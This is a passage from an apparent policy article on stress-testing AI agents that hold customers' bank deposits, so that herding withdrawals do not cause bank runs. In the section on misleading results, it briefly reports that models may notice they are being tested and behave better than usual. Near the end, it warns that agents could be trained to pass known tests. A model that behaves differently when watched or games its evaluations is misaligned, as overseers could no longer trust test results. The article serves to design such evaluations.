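Even a 1 percent failure rate may be too high. If agents met 200 false rumours a year about sound banks, they would bring down two banks a year on average. At 0.1 percent, they would bring down one every five years. A FRAIL game takes up to 180 depositor decisions, so 2,995 games would take up to about 540,000 decisions, which a large AI company could afford. With 1,000 agents and the same 12 rounds per game, that many games would take up to about 36 million decisions, so testers might use small populations for most games and large ones to check the results.

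### Why copies of one model are not independent

It is tempting to count agents instead of episodes. If 10,000 copies of an agent stay calm during one rumour, that looks like 10,000 successes. But the copies share a model, its instructions and the news, so one misleading sentence could have fooled most of them at once. If the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, N agents provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

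N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between agents' decisions is 0.5, the average decision of 10,000 agents varies about as much as the average of two independent agents. Ross and colleagues' variance figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between different models in a trading task, after removing each model's usual response to mispricing. Copies of one model could well be more correlated. Copies don't always agree, as the split among Anand and colleagues' investors showed, but their decisions can still be correlated.

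Test episodes can also be correlated. If a tester uses 30 rumours ten times each, and episodes with the same rumour have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 episodes provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the tester sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Testers should spend their budget on new rumours, banks and wordings before they repeat old ones.

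### What could make the results misleading

Small changes in the wording of instructions could change a test's result. Anand and colleagues repeated their experiment without the financial context, and again with words in place of equations, and reached broadly the same conclusions. That makes their findings more credible, but FRAIL reminded its depositors that heavy withdrawals could mean higher risk, and nobody knows how much that reminder affected their decisions. Testers should use the agent's real instructions and vary the news and the customer's requests. Before release, the agent should also pass when customers write in incomplete sentences.

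A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Breeden raised this problem in her June speech, citing evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that some models behave differently in tests. Invented bank names, round balances and a crisis in the first message would reveal a test. A more realistic test would include weeks of ordinary bills and shopping before the bad news arrived. The tester could also run the agent on real news and balances but block its transfers, then compare its decisions with those in the simulation.

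Real banks will have customers who use different agents and customers who use none. FRAIL used one model for all depositors in each game. Anand and colleagues included 20 investors who never left, but these made no decisions and only counted in the fund's calculations. Without people in the simulation, a tester can't tell whether agents frighten people or whether calm customers steady the agents.

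Language models are an imperfect substitute for human depositors. Rajan and Ruaño found that trying to tune their model made its behaviour less realistic. It would be better to put human volunteers and agents in the same bank-run game, and to base the simulated people in larger tests on the volunteers' choices and on records of past withdrawals. The tester should then repeat the simulation with agents controlling 10, 20 and 40 percent of deposits, both when one company supplies all the agents and when several do.

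### Replaying March 2023 under other names

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank would make a good test because its timing and finances are well documented. But models have been trained on accounts of the failure, including the government's protection of every depositor. An agent could therefore withdraw deposits early because the real bank failed, or keep them there because the real depositors were protected. To prevent this, the tester can move the events to an invented country.

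| Detail | Silicon Valley Bank | Disguised bank |
|---|---|---|
| Main customers | Technology start-ups | Film and television producers |
| Deposits | $166 billion | 66.4 billion crowns |
| Securities sold | $21 billion | 8.4 billion crowns |
| Loss on the sale | $1.8 billion | 720 million crowns |
| Planned share issue | $2.25 billion | 900 million crowns |
| Insurance limit | $250,000 | 100,000 crowns |

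All the bank's figures here are 40 percent of the originals. A model might still recognise the proportions, so some versions should change those too. The new insurance limit also tests whether the agent looks up the rule or assumes the limit is always $250,000.

The replay would then work as follows:

1. The tester releases each piece of news at the hour when the public first learned its equivalent in 2023, with nothing from later reports.
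2. The first episodes contain only simulated people. They should ask for about a quarter of deposits on the day after the announcement, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did. If they don't, the tester corrects the simulation before adding any agents.
3. Agents take over a growing share of the accounts. Some episodes should replace the business customers with households, most of whom are fully insured.
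4. Half the episodes end with a government guarantee and half without one, so that an agent can't do well by counting on a rescue.

The invented country also needs other banks, and most should be sound, because only 22 of the 663 banks that Cipriani and colleagues studied had a run in March 2023. Several of the sound banks should have share prices that fall sharply. An agent fails the test if it gets its customers out of the disguised Silicon Valley Bank but also empties ten sound banks.

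Afterwards, the tester can ask the model whether the story reminds it of a real event. A "no" is weak evidence, because a model may recognise a story without mentioning it. A reverse version gives better evidence. It keeps the start-ups, the bond sale and the worried investors but gives the bank far more equity and mostly insured customers. An agent that reads the accounts should be much less likely to withdraw deposits from this bank, while one that relies on memory will probably still withdraw them.

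### Step three: monitoring after release

A company would normally release a new agent to a few customers first. This catches faulty transfers and confusing messages, but it can't reveal herding, because withdrawals by 1 percent of customers won't endanger a bank or alarm anyone else. The company therefore has to keep monitoring the agent as more people use it.

For each withdrawal, the company should record the time, the amount, how much of it was insured, the model version, the evidence the agent used and the customer's answer. It could send a regulator daily totals for each bank without naming customers. The totals should include the deposits that agents could move as well as those they did, so that the regulator can calculate each bank's delegated share.

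Herding should be visible in these totals well before a crisis. Suppose 10,000 customers use the same agent, and fear causes an average of ten withdrawals a day. If each customer's agent decides independently, the daily number will usually be between 4 and 16. If it is zero on most days and several hundred on a few, the agents are reacting to the same thing. Regulators would then want to know whether there was real bad news on those days or only rumours.

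The company should repeat the first two steps each time it changes the model. A tester needs about 600 independent tests of each version to have a good chance of noticing that needless exits have risen from 2 to 5 percent. The company should also move customers to the new version gradually, because updating every agent overnight would introduce any new fault to all of them at once.

An agent trained on its past results may learn to withdraw too often. Anand and colleagues also tested simple programs that learned by trial and error over 500,000 practice rounds. When the fund could default, the programs learned to leave too often, even when staying paid more on average, because occasional large losses made them less likely to stay. Companies train language models differently, but a company that heavily penalised its agent each time it failed to leave in time might make it overcautious in the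 same way.

If monitoring reveals a fault, the company should be able to stop the faulty version from making withdrawals while still letting customers move money themselves. Trapping their money could itself start a panic.

### What central banks are simulating

The Bank of England has done the most visible work on simulating AI agents, but that work covers trading rather than deposits. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (Bank of England, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests.

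Breeden (2026) rejected that criticism on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She told the committee that the Bank was working with other countries on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. Her letter does not mention deposits.

In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched these simulations jointly with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) compares language models that manage investment portfolios with programs that follow fixed rules. The topics listed on its poster include what causes similar decisions, how stress amplifies them and which interventions help. The partners plan to publish a report but have not announced any results.

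Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. The article still describes the agents in Logos as portfolio managers. The committee also judged that firms were still making only limited use of agents in the functions most important to the financial system. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 percent of the firms that answered in full used agents that can act within set limits, and 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered firms' own agents, so it doesn't show how much money consumers' agents could move.

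The Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Such a test could include a fast outflow of deposits. This would show whether banks could survive the outflow, but not whether real agents would cause it.

Research elsewhere has the same gap. The Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee tested investment decisions. *Ex Machina* is closer to deposits, and Anand and colleagues say its lessons extend to bank runs, but its investors have no insurance and no bills to pay. The paper does not represent the ECB's official view. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) included a special feature on AI adoption and financial stability in November.

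Central banks could adapt Logos, which BIS intends as a reusable foundation for later research. To study deposits, its partners would have to replace the portfolio managers with depositors and add a bank balance sheet, deposit insurance and payment limits. That looks manageable, since Fu and colleagues built a simpler version without a central bank's data and posted their code.

### Who could run the tests and publish the results

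The company that makes an agent is best placed to run the first step, because it can test every version before release. Outsiders should repeat some of the tests, since the company has a commercial reason to choose easy ones. Consumer groups and universities could do this with ordinary accounts and a copy of a banking app.

The second step needs a simulation that includes agents from several competing companies and realistic data on banks' assets and customers. Companies are unlikely to share unreleased models with each other, and banks won't publish their customers' balances, so a central bank could run this step with an institute that tests AI models. The Bank of England already works with Britain's AI Security Institute to understand the risks that advanced agents pose to financial stability.

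Testers should publish their methods and each agent's results, including the number of independent episodes and the model version. They should keep some of the test rumours and web pages secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise, companies will train their agents to pass the tests, and attackers will learn what makes an agent withdraw. Testers should share results for named banks only with supervisors, because a report that agents could empty a particular bank in 40 minutes might persuade its customers to withdraw their money before the agents do.

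No regulator yet requires companies to put their agents through such a test, but banks could give them a reason to. Banks that now restrict outside agents could agree to let an agent send money once it passes an independent test, and withdraw that access if an updated version fails.
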